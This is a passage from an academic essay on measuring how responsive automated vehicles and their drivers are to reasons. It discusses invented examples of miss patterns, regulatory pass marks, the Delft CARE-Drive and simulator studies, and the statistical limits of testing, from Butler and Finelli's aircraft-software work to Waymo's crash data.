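The graded reading makes the problem worse. Fei would have reacted correctly if the noise had been slightly different, so the nearest scenario in which she does is about as close to the actual one as possible. By Coates and Swenson's measure, she is therefore highly responsible for her slips, more so than Marcia is for staying on the couch.

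Two cases in Storrs-Fox's *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* (2025) suggest that no scale of responsiveness could fix this. Adelle has a seizure that leaves her able to avoid hitting Ed with a crowbar, but makes that ability slightly less reliable. By bad luck, the seizure causes her to hit him. Amelie has a similar seizure and her ability is just as reliable, but she hits Ed of her own accord, not because of the seizure. Amelie is responsible for hitting Ed and Adelle isn't, although both were equally able to avoid it. Storrs-Fox says that Adelle was "impelled", and proposes that an action is impelled when it doesn't manifest what the person cares about. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a seizure is a different mechanism from a decision. That is plausible for Adelle, but harder to say of the noise in Fei's ordinary attention.

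If a car's miss was like Fei's, so that the car would stop in nearly every rerun of the same scene, the miss doesn't show that the car is unresponsive. Still, if a fleet misses 4 people in 1,000 and meets 50,000 a year, its operator can expect about 200 misses, even though it can't predict any one of them. Fei can't make her brain more reliable, but the operator can reduce the number of misses by lowering the speed, adding a camera or running fewer cars. The operator is responsible for choosing to run the fleet at that error rate, and the unpredictability of each miss doesn't excuse that choice.

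### Two systems with the same score

Two cars, Alder and Birch, each go through the same 1,000 scenarios. Every scenario has somebody in the road, and in 50 of them that person uses a wheelchair. Both cars stop 950 times. Alder's misses are scattered, while Birch misses every wheelchair user and nobody else. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Alder stops for | Birch stops for |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wheelchair users | 47 (94%) | 0 (0%) |
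| 950 other people | 903 (95.1%) | 950 (100%) |
| All 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The shared score of 95 per cent is accurate, but a wheelchair user can learn almost nothing from it about her own risk. With Alder, she runs about the same risk as everyone else. With Birch, her chances are no better the second time she crosses than the first. The score also depends on who uses the street. Outside a hospital where one person in five uses a wheelchair, Alder would still stop for 94.8 per cent of people, but Birch would stop for only 80 per cent.

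Birch's misses are easier to describe than Alder's but no more intelligible, because an intelligible pattern has to come from following the reasons, and a wheelchair makes no difference to whether a car should brake. Birch's mistake also differs from Fei's, since Birch would not stop in any number of reruns. Its makers could have discovered the gap by testing it with a single dummy in a wheelchair.

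Birch's fault has the advantage that engineers can name it, so they can collect pictures of wheelchairs and retrain the classifier. They have no obvious place to start with Alder's 50 misses. Those misses may seem scattered only because nobody has found their common feature yet. If 40 of them turn out to involve people standing in front of a bright shop window, Alder has a gap as well.

### Minimums, weights and profiles

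The most direct remedy is to require a minimum for each kind of reason. If a car has to stop for at least 90 per cent of every group, Alder passes and Birch fails. But the result depends on how the groups are drawn up. If the wheelchair users are placed in a group of 500 people "not on foot", along with cyclists, scooter riders and others, Birch stops for 450, which is exactly 90 per cent. With very small groups, a reliable car can fail by chance. If there are 40 groups of 25 scenarios, a car that is 95 per cent reliable in every group would fall below the minimum in about five.

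Weighting the scenarios by what is at stake is right for some comparisons. Missing 50 people is worse than missing 50 cardboard boxes, and an unweighted score doesn't reflect that. But the stakes don't justify the weights needed to push Birch's score below 90 per cent. Each scenario with a wheelchair user would have to count more than 2.1 times as much as any other, and a wheelchair user's life is worth no more than anyone else's. The problem with Birch is that all the misses fall on the same people, and a weighted sum still lets good results elsewhere offset those misses.

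A tester could also publish the whole profile without combining the rows into one score, which would keep the difference between Birch and Alder visible. But one car ranks above another on a profile only if it does at least as well in every row, and here each car does better in one. A regulator who has to approve or reject Birch must still decide how much the zero matters. If she does so without a stated rule, she is applying weights or minimums that nobody else can inspect.

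These remedies work better together. The profile should come first because the other two depend on it. Minimums can then exclude cars like Birch, and weights can help choose among the remaining cars. Registering and acting should have separate minimums.

### A scale with a pass mark for each use

On this mixed view, responsiveness comes in degrees, and people set a threshold for each use. This explains how the same car can be acceptable in a depot but not in a city. As with speed limits, which we accept anyway, the drawback is that a tiny difference can decide the outcome. A car that scores 95.1 per cent may be allowed on sale when one that scores 94.9 per cent is not.

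The mixed view is harder to combine with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of systems that fail the tracking condition. They compare such systems to people acting under potent drugs or phobias, whose behaviour is under causal but not rational control. That sounds like a difference in kind. But if the threshold depends on the purpose, a car that drives out of the depot gate would go from rational control to something like a phobia without any change in the car. It seems better to say that the car is equally responsive on both sides of the gate, but needs to be more responsive on the street.

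Ratti finds it unclear whether the 2018 account allows degrees, but extends the continuum when adapting the theory to science. On this proposal, scientists' "epistemic control" over an instrument, a method or a whole project grows as two conditions are more fully met. Tracking requires the item to respond to the standards that the relevant scientists accept, and tracing requires some of those scientists to understand how it works. Biologists can check each step of a polymerase chain reaction, a routine method for copying DNA, against current benchmarks and explain how it led to the result. If a neural network sorts medical images by stray non-medical information, scientists may be unable to establish what its output responds to.

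This definition includes no rule for how much tracing makes up for a loss of tracking, so it may be impossible to rank two tools with different strengths on the continuum. It also partly measures how well people can check a tool. Ratti accepts that a tool can be easy to track and trace and still fail to meet the accepted standards. Engineers who know exactly whom Birch misses, and why, would have a good deal of epistemic control over a car that never stops for wheelchair users. A regulator therefore can't use a high degree of epistemic control in place of a threshold for responsiveness.

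### Who sets the mark

In Ratti's examples, the community of scientists that uses a method also sets its standards and has an interest in catching errors. On the road, the people who suffer from a car's errors are mostly not those who build or operate it. A manufacturer knows the most about what is technically possible, but it pays for every improvement and profits from a lower standard. An operator has similar interests.

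A majority vote among the people at risk wouldn't protect them all. If the 1,000 people in the scenarios each voted for the car that was safer for them, Birch would win by 950 votes to 50, because it never misses anyone who isn't in a wheelchair. A public regulator could better insist on a minimum for every group, provided it consults the groups that would lose such a vote and sets the minimum before it sees the results.

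Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't settle who should decide. Their tracking condition leaves open which human reasons are relevant, and disagreement about that will affect the threshold too. They do give users a role in checking the system. In their example, a pilot should check before a flight, or have others check for him, whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and designers should make such checks possible. The driver of Birch has the same duty, and he can't carry it out if he has been told only the 95 per cent figure.

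## Experiments that vary the reasons and record the response

Few researchers have tried to measure how real systems respond to reasons, and much of the work comes from one group at Delft University of Technology. The group came closest to the counterfactual test in its work on a car stuck behind a cyclist.

### A cyclist on a no-passing road

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, to choose between overtaking a cyclist and staying behind. The scene imitates a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a slow cyclist because double solid lines forbade it to cross into the empty opposite lane. Each model received a still image from the driver's seat and a description that included speeds, distances and the 24 seconds the car had already spent behind the cyclist.

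The researchers used three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions. One prompt told the model only that it was the decision-making part of an automated vehicle. Other prompts added 13 kinds of human reason, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness. Some also told the model to reason step by step ("chain of thought") or to compare the two options as separate branches ("tree of thought"). The table shows how often each model overtook in 30 runs.

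| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons and chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reasons and tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Suryana and colleagues report that the models also never overtook when the prompt asked for a chain or tree of thought but stated no reasons. The picture and the figures stayed the same throughout, so the added text must have caused the change, though it is harder to say how.

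Every prompt included the delay and the empty lane. Without the stated reasons, the models may have failed to recognise that a delay counts in favour of overtaking, which would be a failure of receptivity. Or they may have recognised this but treated the ban on crossing the line as absolute. The added text also included a policy for weighing the reasons, which put avoiding physical harm first and balanced the other reasons against each other. Under that policy, the ban is one consideration among several, so a model that simply follows instructions would be more willing to break it.

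The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4.1 can act on reasons it is given than that it can recognise them unaided. An interviewer who asks a driver about a ball rolling into the road has the same problem, because the question supplies the reason. The nano model's results are ambiguous too, because it would stay behind whether it never took in the reasons or took them in but ignored them.

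All 13 reasons appeared together, so the result can't be attributed to any single one. A natural control would be a policy that puts the law first, which should keep the car behind the cyclist. Another would be text of the same length that contains no reasons. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the second kind of control on models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path, replacing the reasoning with filler of equal length to test whether its content matters.

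Agreement with experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The list of reasons and the preferred answer both came from the group's earlier interviews with experts on automated vehicles. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), only one expert explicitly said that the vehicle should follow the cyclist, and that expert was the only one with a legal background. Several others described the human driver taking control to overtake, an option the models didn't have.

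Suryana and colleagues then kept only the two configurations that had matched the experts in all 30 runs. Since the experts' answer was to overtake, this selected the configurations most ready to overtake. They accept that this selection may partly explain the responsiveness they later found.

### Changing the facts

The researchers next tested the two remaining configurations, both using GPT-4.1, in three scenes. In one, the opposite lane was empty. In another, a car was approaching in that lane, 8.5 seconds from a collision. In the third, the opposite lane was empty but a vehicle was waiting behind. The researchers also varied whether the model could explain itself at any length or only in a few sentences. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model overtook.

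| Scene | Chain, no limit | Chain, few sentences | Tree, no limit | Tree, few sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 | 97 | 77 | 97 |
| Oncoming car | 30 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Vehicle behind | 17 | 10 | 40 | 3 |

With a tree of thought and no limit, GPT-4.1 overtook slightly *more* often when a car was coming. The difference is only five runs and may be chance, but an oncoming car is an additional reason to stay behind and should have reduced overtaking. Suryana and colleagues treat the 93 per cent as strong agreement with the experts, and chose the tree of thought for the rest of the study partly because of it. But the original scene had an empty opposite lane, so the experts' answer doesn't obviously extend to this one. (Overtaking may still have been defensible. The paper cites a study in which real drivers overtook cyclists with an average of about 3.3 seconds to spare.)

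In the second stage, the researchers kept the picture of the oncoming car and changed the facts in the text. They combined five times to collision, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, with three following times, the presence or absence of a vehicle behind and of a passenger in a hurry, and the two explanation lengths. This makes 120 combinations and, at 30 runs each, 3,600 decisions. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability *p* of overtaking:

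ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.953 + 3.015*T* + 1.330*B* − 0.872*U* − 0.049*F* − 4.184*L*

Here *T* is the time to collision and *F* is the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *B*, *U* and *L* are 1 if there is a vehicle behind, an urgent passenger or a limit on the explanation, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Raising *e* to the power of a variable's coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of overtaking change when that variable goes from 0 to 1. With every variable at 0, the predicted probability of overtaking is 12.4%.

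| Change from that baseline | Odds ratio | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time to collision | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Longest following time | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The overtaking rate generally rose with the time to collision, as it should, since a larger gap weakens the reason to stay behind. But after 18 or 24 seconds of following, the rate levelled off and sometimes fell at the largest gaps. If those falls are real, they violate the order condition. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the number that represented it in the prompt, because the picture never changed.

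In this stage, a vehicle behind made overtaking more likely. On the empty road, with the same prompt, it had reduced overtaking from 77 to 40 per cent. If a driver waiting behind is a reason to overtake when a car is coming, that ought to be at least as good a reason when the road is clear. The regression can't show this conflict because it uses only runs with an oncoming car.

The passenger's hurry had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. A cautious driver might reasonably ignore the hurry, but it's hard to see why it should count against overtaking.

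Following time had no significant effect, although delay was meant to be one of the main reasons to overtake. The paper puts the start of a cyclist's discomfort at 10 seconds and the start of a driver's impatience at 15, but the shortest following time tested was 12 seconds. The test would therefore have missed the response of a model that became more likely to overtake at 10 seconds and did not change after that.

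The prompt stated the 13 reasons in every run of this stage. Without matching runs that omitted them, the results can't show whether stating the reasons made GPT-4.1 sensitive to the gap or whether it would have been sensitive anyway.

### A limit on words

Limiting the length of the explanation changed the odds of overtaking more than anything else. It divided them by about 66, whereas going from the smallest gap to the largest multiplied them by 20. For example, with the largest gap, a vehicle behind and the shortest following time, the formula predicts overtaking in 92 per cent of runs without the limit and 14 per cent with it.

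A word limit is no reason to stay behind a cyclist, so this looks like a clear failure of the likeness condition. A possible defence is that the model works out its answer partly by writing. Limiting what it writes would then change the mechanism, so the two lengths would involve different mechanisms that need separate tests.

On that reading, the short version looks better in one respect, because it overtook in 97 per cent of runs on the empty road and never when a car was coming 8.5 seconds away. The limit therefore did not simply make the model more cautious. But the short version's overtaking rate stayed close to zero for almost every gap, including the large ones, so it apparently responded to the presence of a car and hardly at all to how far away it was.

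The paper is inconsistent about which version produced the perfect scores in the first stage. According to the method description, explanations had no length limit, but according to the results section, they were a few sentences long. Later runs on the same empty road support the results section's account. With short explanations, GPT-4.1 overtook in 29 of 30 runs under either prompt, compared with 15 and 23 without a limit. If that account is right, the contrast between 0 and 30 comes from the version that would rarely overtake when a car was approaching.

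The long version is also slow. With a tree of thought and an oncoming car, it took an average of 19.6 seconds to answer, more than twice the 8.5-second gap it was meant to assess. The traffic would have changed by then, so the answer would come too late to count as registering the gap. The researchers used short explanations when they connected the model to a moving simulation, and the car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when another car was coming.

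Other work suggests that prompts can have large effects of this kind. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) compared six ways of phrasing a control task. For one model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, asking for a chain of thought cut the share of runs in which it chose its most common action from 98 to 49 per cent. The paper concludes that a null result from a single prompt is not evidence about the model. That caution applies to the zeros in *CARE-Drive*, which came from a few prompts and may be weak evidence of what the same models would do if someone described their role differently.

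### Newer models that choose a path

GPT-4.1 was already an old model when *CARE-Drive* appeared. Suryana and colleagues left out newer models, such as GPT-5.2, because of cost and access. As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated the study with newer models, but a related test produced very different results.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) examines vision-language-action models, which produce a path for the car as well as text. It inserts reasoning that calls for incompatible actions in the same scene, such as emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model could use the camera images or the car's recent movements. The inserted reasoning had no measurable effect on one model, AlpaMayo-1.5, in any configuration. It had a small effect on another, OpenREAD, once the images were removed.

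*CausalDriveBench* concludes that these models produce the language alongside the path, so the language doesn't determine the path. If that is right, a reason can appear in the text without affecting the decision. In *CARE-Drive*, the text contained the decision, so its results can't show that a model that steers directly would respond to stated reasons.

A system is sometimes right to ignore inserted reasoning. If the road ahead is clear, an inserted sentence about making an emergency stop doesn't give the system a reason to stop, and a good driver would disregard it too. A fairer test would insert reasons that apply to the scene, such as a new instruction to leave cyclists more room.

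### Writing the reasons down as formulas

Before *CARE-Drive*, the Delft group tried stating the reasons mathematically. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) scored a simulated car from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfied each of three people. A policymaker wants it to stay in its lane, a cyclist wants space and dislikes being followed, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below 0.7, the software plans a new path.

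Without this supervisor, the car followed the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal, while the driver's score fell to zero. With it, the driver's score fell below the limit after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed the line, overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. This design makes receptivity and reactivity easy to separate, because the scores show which reason the software registered and when. However, the researchers programmed the car's reaction, so it is not a finding.

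The results also depend heavily on the formulas used for the scores. After 10 seconds of close following, the driver's score is *e* to the power −0.2(*t* − 10), where *t* is the total time in seconds, so it falls to about 0.14 at 20 seconds. For a car *d* metres over the centre line, the policymaker's score is *e* to the power −0.2*d*. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and still scores 0.70, just enough to avoid triggering the supervisor. A real policymaker would probably give it a lower score.

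In a companion paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, used similar formulas to compare four complete paths. The car could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. The score of a path is

*S* = *B*(*w*) × (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃)

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the three people's scores for that path and the weights *w* set how much each person counts. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake came first and staying behind came last. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winner.

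The factor *B*(*w*) is meant to discourage ignoring anyone. It is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero. But it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number and, unless it is zero, can't change which path scores highest. A cyclist with a weight of 1 per cent would have almost no influence on the choice, although someone reading the low total might at least notice the problem.

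This method could help a tester specify what a car should do if people's priorities changed, but she would still have to run the car to see whether it does so. Suryana and colleagues also acknowledge that the formulas may not match how people see the situation. For example, a police officer might regard crossing the line as simply illegal, not as a matter of degree.

### Drivers who must notice the failure

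All these studies leave out the driver. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. Once in every automated trial, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The study therefore concerns the cases where a human backup matters most, when the machine has missed the reason.

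The drivers used two control modes. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel, so the driver could feel the automation's steering and correct it continuously. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to take over, and it gradually resumed steering after the driver had eased off for a second.

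Drivers reacted sooner under shared control than under traded control, used less peak force and kept a longer minimum time to collision. Some of the gap in reaction times may come from how George and colleagues defined a reaction in each mode. Under shared control, it began when the driver's force opposed the automation's, and under traded control, it began when the driver gained authority over the wheel. The difference in minimum time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, but the evidence for it is weaker (*p* = 0.03).

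After each trial, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the vehicle had understood his or her intentions. Another link was significant but the opposite of what they predicted, as slower reactions went with a *stronger* feeling of control. If no links existed, 15 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce 0.75 false positives on average. The simplest correction for this requires *p* below about 0.0033, which the result for opposing forces meets (*p* = 0.001) but the one for slow reactions doesn't (*p* = 0.014).

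The automation followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone's intentions. George and colleagues point out that some drivers nevertheless felt understood when the path happened to suit them, and warn that feeling in control doesn't prove that a person is in control. A questionnaire can't replace a test of what the car would have done if the driver had wanted something else.

The drivers also knew that the automation might fail and that they had to step in if it did. It failed in every automated trial, so they were probably more alert than someone whose car has driven faultlessly for months. The study recorded when they moved the wheel but not when they noticed the danger, so a slow reaction could reflect poor receptivity or poor reactivity.

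### What Tesla users reported

People who use automation every day can describe longer experience. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta for remarks about safety or trust. They judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they called tracking the driver's reasons. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane gives these totals:

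| What the driver reported | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

The association is strong, but the researchers inferred both the tracking and the feeling from the same remarks. A driver's complaint about a sudden stop would count as evidence for both. Nobody varied the reasons or the facts, so the interviews can suggest scenarios for a counterfactual test but can't replace one.

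In one of the 13 reports of feeling safe without tracking, the driver kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override any sudden braking. The car had not followed the driver's reasons, but the car and driver together could. The study's coding covers only the automation, so it would be misleading if applied to the whole system.

It also covers only the driver's reasons. Another user distrusted the car because it would slam on the brakes when it detected a pedestrian on a crossing. Suryana and colleagues use this as an example of a failure to track, but the braking might well track the pedestrian's reasons.

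### The experiment nobody has run

Each study covers a different part of the test for a human-machine system:

| Study | Changes human reasons | Changes the facts | Includes a driver | Separates registering from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE-Drive* | Yes, all 13 together | Yes, mostly in text | No | No |
| Suryana and colleagues on supervision | No | Only as the simulation unfolds | No | Yes, by design |
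| Suryana and colleagues on four paths | Yes, through weights | No | No | No |
| George and colleagues | No | Only where the danger arises | Yes | No |
| Suryana and colleagues on Tesla users | No | No | Yes, in recollection | No |

None of these experiments changes one reason at a time in a system that includes a driver and then traces its effect from the camera to the brakes or steering wheel. The simulator that George and colleagues used could be adapted for this. The motorcyclist would be in the car's path in only some trials. The automation would detect him in half of the trials of each kind, and an alert would sound in half of the trials where it did. An eye tracker could record when the driver saw him, and the software's logs could record whether the automation gave top priority to avoiding him. Researchers could then trace a crash to a particular failure, such as a late alert or a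 driver who saw the motorcyclist and froze.

A second set of trials would keep the road the same and change what people want. The operator might tell the car to give motorcyclists twice as much room, and the driver might or might not be told. If the driver then steered back every time the car moved over, the automation would be following the operator's reason, but the system as a whole would not.

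Even this would leave out the slow mechanism, through which near misses lead to new rules or retraining. A simulator session lasts 90 minutes, so testing that mechanism would require following a company instead of a driver.

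## What finitely many tests can establish

Suppose researchers ran that experiment, and the car and its driver avoided the motorcyclist in every trial. How much this would prove depends on the claim. Weak reactivity requires the system to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario. One avoided crash confirms it, provided the records show that the car swerved because of the motorcyclist. No finite series of crashes could refute it, because the system might still react in some scenario that nobody has tried. (An engineer could refute it in another way, by showing that neither the planner nor the driver has a working connection to the brakes or the steering.)

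Regular receptivity concerns the whole pattern of hits and misses, including those in scenarios nobody will ever run. Tests that reveal violations of the order or likeness condition can count against it, but one violation doesn't disprove it, because Fischer and Ravizza allow for some mistakes. Hits support it only if the untested scenarios resemble the tested ones. The same limits apply to tests of the stronger reactivity condition for systems.

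Weak reactivity is easy to confirm because it rules out so little. Ten scenarios that differ only in the strength of the reason, each ending in a hit or a miss, can produce 1,024 different records. Weak reactivity requires at least one hit, which excludes only the record with ten misses. The order condition allows just 11 records, since the hits must either start at one of the ten strengths and continue at every greater strength or never start. It excludes the other 1,013, so knowing that a car satisfies it makes the car's behavior far more predictable than knowing that the car is weakly reactive.

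A tester can use the order condition to run fewer tests, but she then assumes part of the pattern she meant to test. For example, she would infer from a hit at the third strength that the seven stronger scenarios are also hits, without running them.

### Thirty runs without a miss

Since nobody can run every scenario, testers usually settle for a claim about a rate. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the range that matters. The chance of *n* independent successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a flawless series would have had only a 5% chance:

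(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 runs without a miss, 0.05^(1/30) is about 0.905, which gives a bound of 9.5%. When *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Lowering the bound to 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in 30 runs raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.9%.

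The 95% measures the method's reliability. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a car that fails 9.5% of the time, about one of them would get through 30 runs without a failure. If one of these manufacturers could repeat the series and report only a flawless one, it would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts. Testers therefore have to fix the number of runs in advance and publish every series.

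The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the range the claim covers. Thirty runs of one scene are evidence only about that scene. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, they count as one run.

The number of scenes grows quickly with the number of conditions. The 120 combinations in the cyclist experiment by Suryana and colleagues came from only five conditions (5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2). Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the total. Ten more, such as rain, glare or a parked van, would make 122,880 combinations and, at 30 runs each, nearly 3.7 million decisions. At ten seconds per decision, the original 3,600 decisions take ten hours, while 3.7 million take about 14 months.

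Even perfect results would leave much uncertainty about individual combinations. If a system made no mistake in any of the 3,600 runs, the tester could be 95% confident that its average failure rate across the combinations was below about 0.08%. But the 95% upper bound for any one combination would be 9.5%. Making the bounds hold for all 120 combinations at once with 95% confidence would, with the simplest correction, raise each to 22.9%.

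She can save runs by covering every *pair* of values instead of every combination. For this design, 15 well-chosen combinations are enough, which means 450 runs. This assumes that no failure requires three conditions at once. A car that fails to detect people only when they have bicycles, wear dark clothes, and are in the rain could easily pass these tests.

### From aircraft software to driverless cars

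Engineers confronted these limits in aircraft long before they did in cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would only reduce the average wait to 114 years.

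Repairing the software after each failure doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how one program's failure rate would keep falling as programmers removed its bugs. To meet the requirement, they would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

The testing time required depends on how often the system handles inputs, and a flight control system handles ten or more a second. For a system that handles one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli's formula gives only 1.32 years. The slow process through which a company changes its rules also involves few decisions, but it can't be tested that quickly because the company's staff can't make ten decisions a second.

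Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. If an observer starts with a special kind of ignorance about a program and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

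*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. After 1,000 faultless hours, she should therefore give only even odds that the next 1,000 will be faultless too. To give even odds on a billion faultless hours, she would need to have already seen a billion of them.

They also give an example of diminishing returns from debugging. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

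Engineers have learned this lesson to some extent. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. If some crashes were fatal, estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far.

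Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars in terms of deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

There are now far more of them. Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo compares its injury crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities:

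| Injury crashes | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, the rate is probably below 0.03 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on the streets where Waymo operates.

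The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't meet their test. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it hasn't yet driven enough to analyse the fatal ones separately. Even if nobody had died, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark. The benchmark also covers motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that it hardly ever snows in these cities, and that the comparison can't adjust for differences such as the time of day.

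An independent study supports the general result on a smaller scale. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that police record and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The overall reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the cars had 4% more crashes, but the sample was small.

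Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports one objection to comparing Waymo's accident rate with that of human drivers: the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This matters for judging Waymo's software against a human with the same equipment, but a car that brakes for a pedestrian has responded to her, whichever component triggered the braking.

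The engineer Phil Koopman makes the other objection, that dashboards of total figures can give too little weight to unusual cases, and it is stronger here. If one in 100 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes involved a wheelchair user, human drivers would have had about one such crash. A car three times as dangerous to wheelchair users would have had a 6% chance of no such crashes, so a record of none wouldn't rule out such a car at the usual 5% level.

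Crash records are also a poor measure of what a car registered. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, there is no crash to count, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The company calls the figures "retrospective validation" and uses separate methods to decide whether its cars are ready.

### Getting more from few tests

A tester with a small budget can choose scenarios by kind of reason instead of drawing them all at random. If wheelchair users are one in 1,000 of the people a car meets, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of including none. If she instead runs 50 tests for each of 20 kinds of reason, a flawless result for one kind puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 5.8%. But she has to assume that her list includes every kind that matters and that the tests within each kind are a fair sample. For example, a car that misses wheelchairs only at night will pass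 if all the wheelchair tests take place by day.

When failures are rare, it can be quicker to search for them. A search program might take a scene in which the car only just missed someone and keep altering it to make the gap smaller. A single failure refutes the claim that the car never fails, provided the scene could occur. But the tester can't infer a failure rate from the results. If 40 of 200 scenes from such a search end in a collision, the car may still fail in far fewer than 20% of ordinary scenes.

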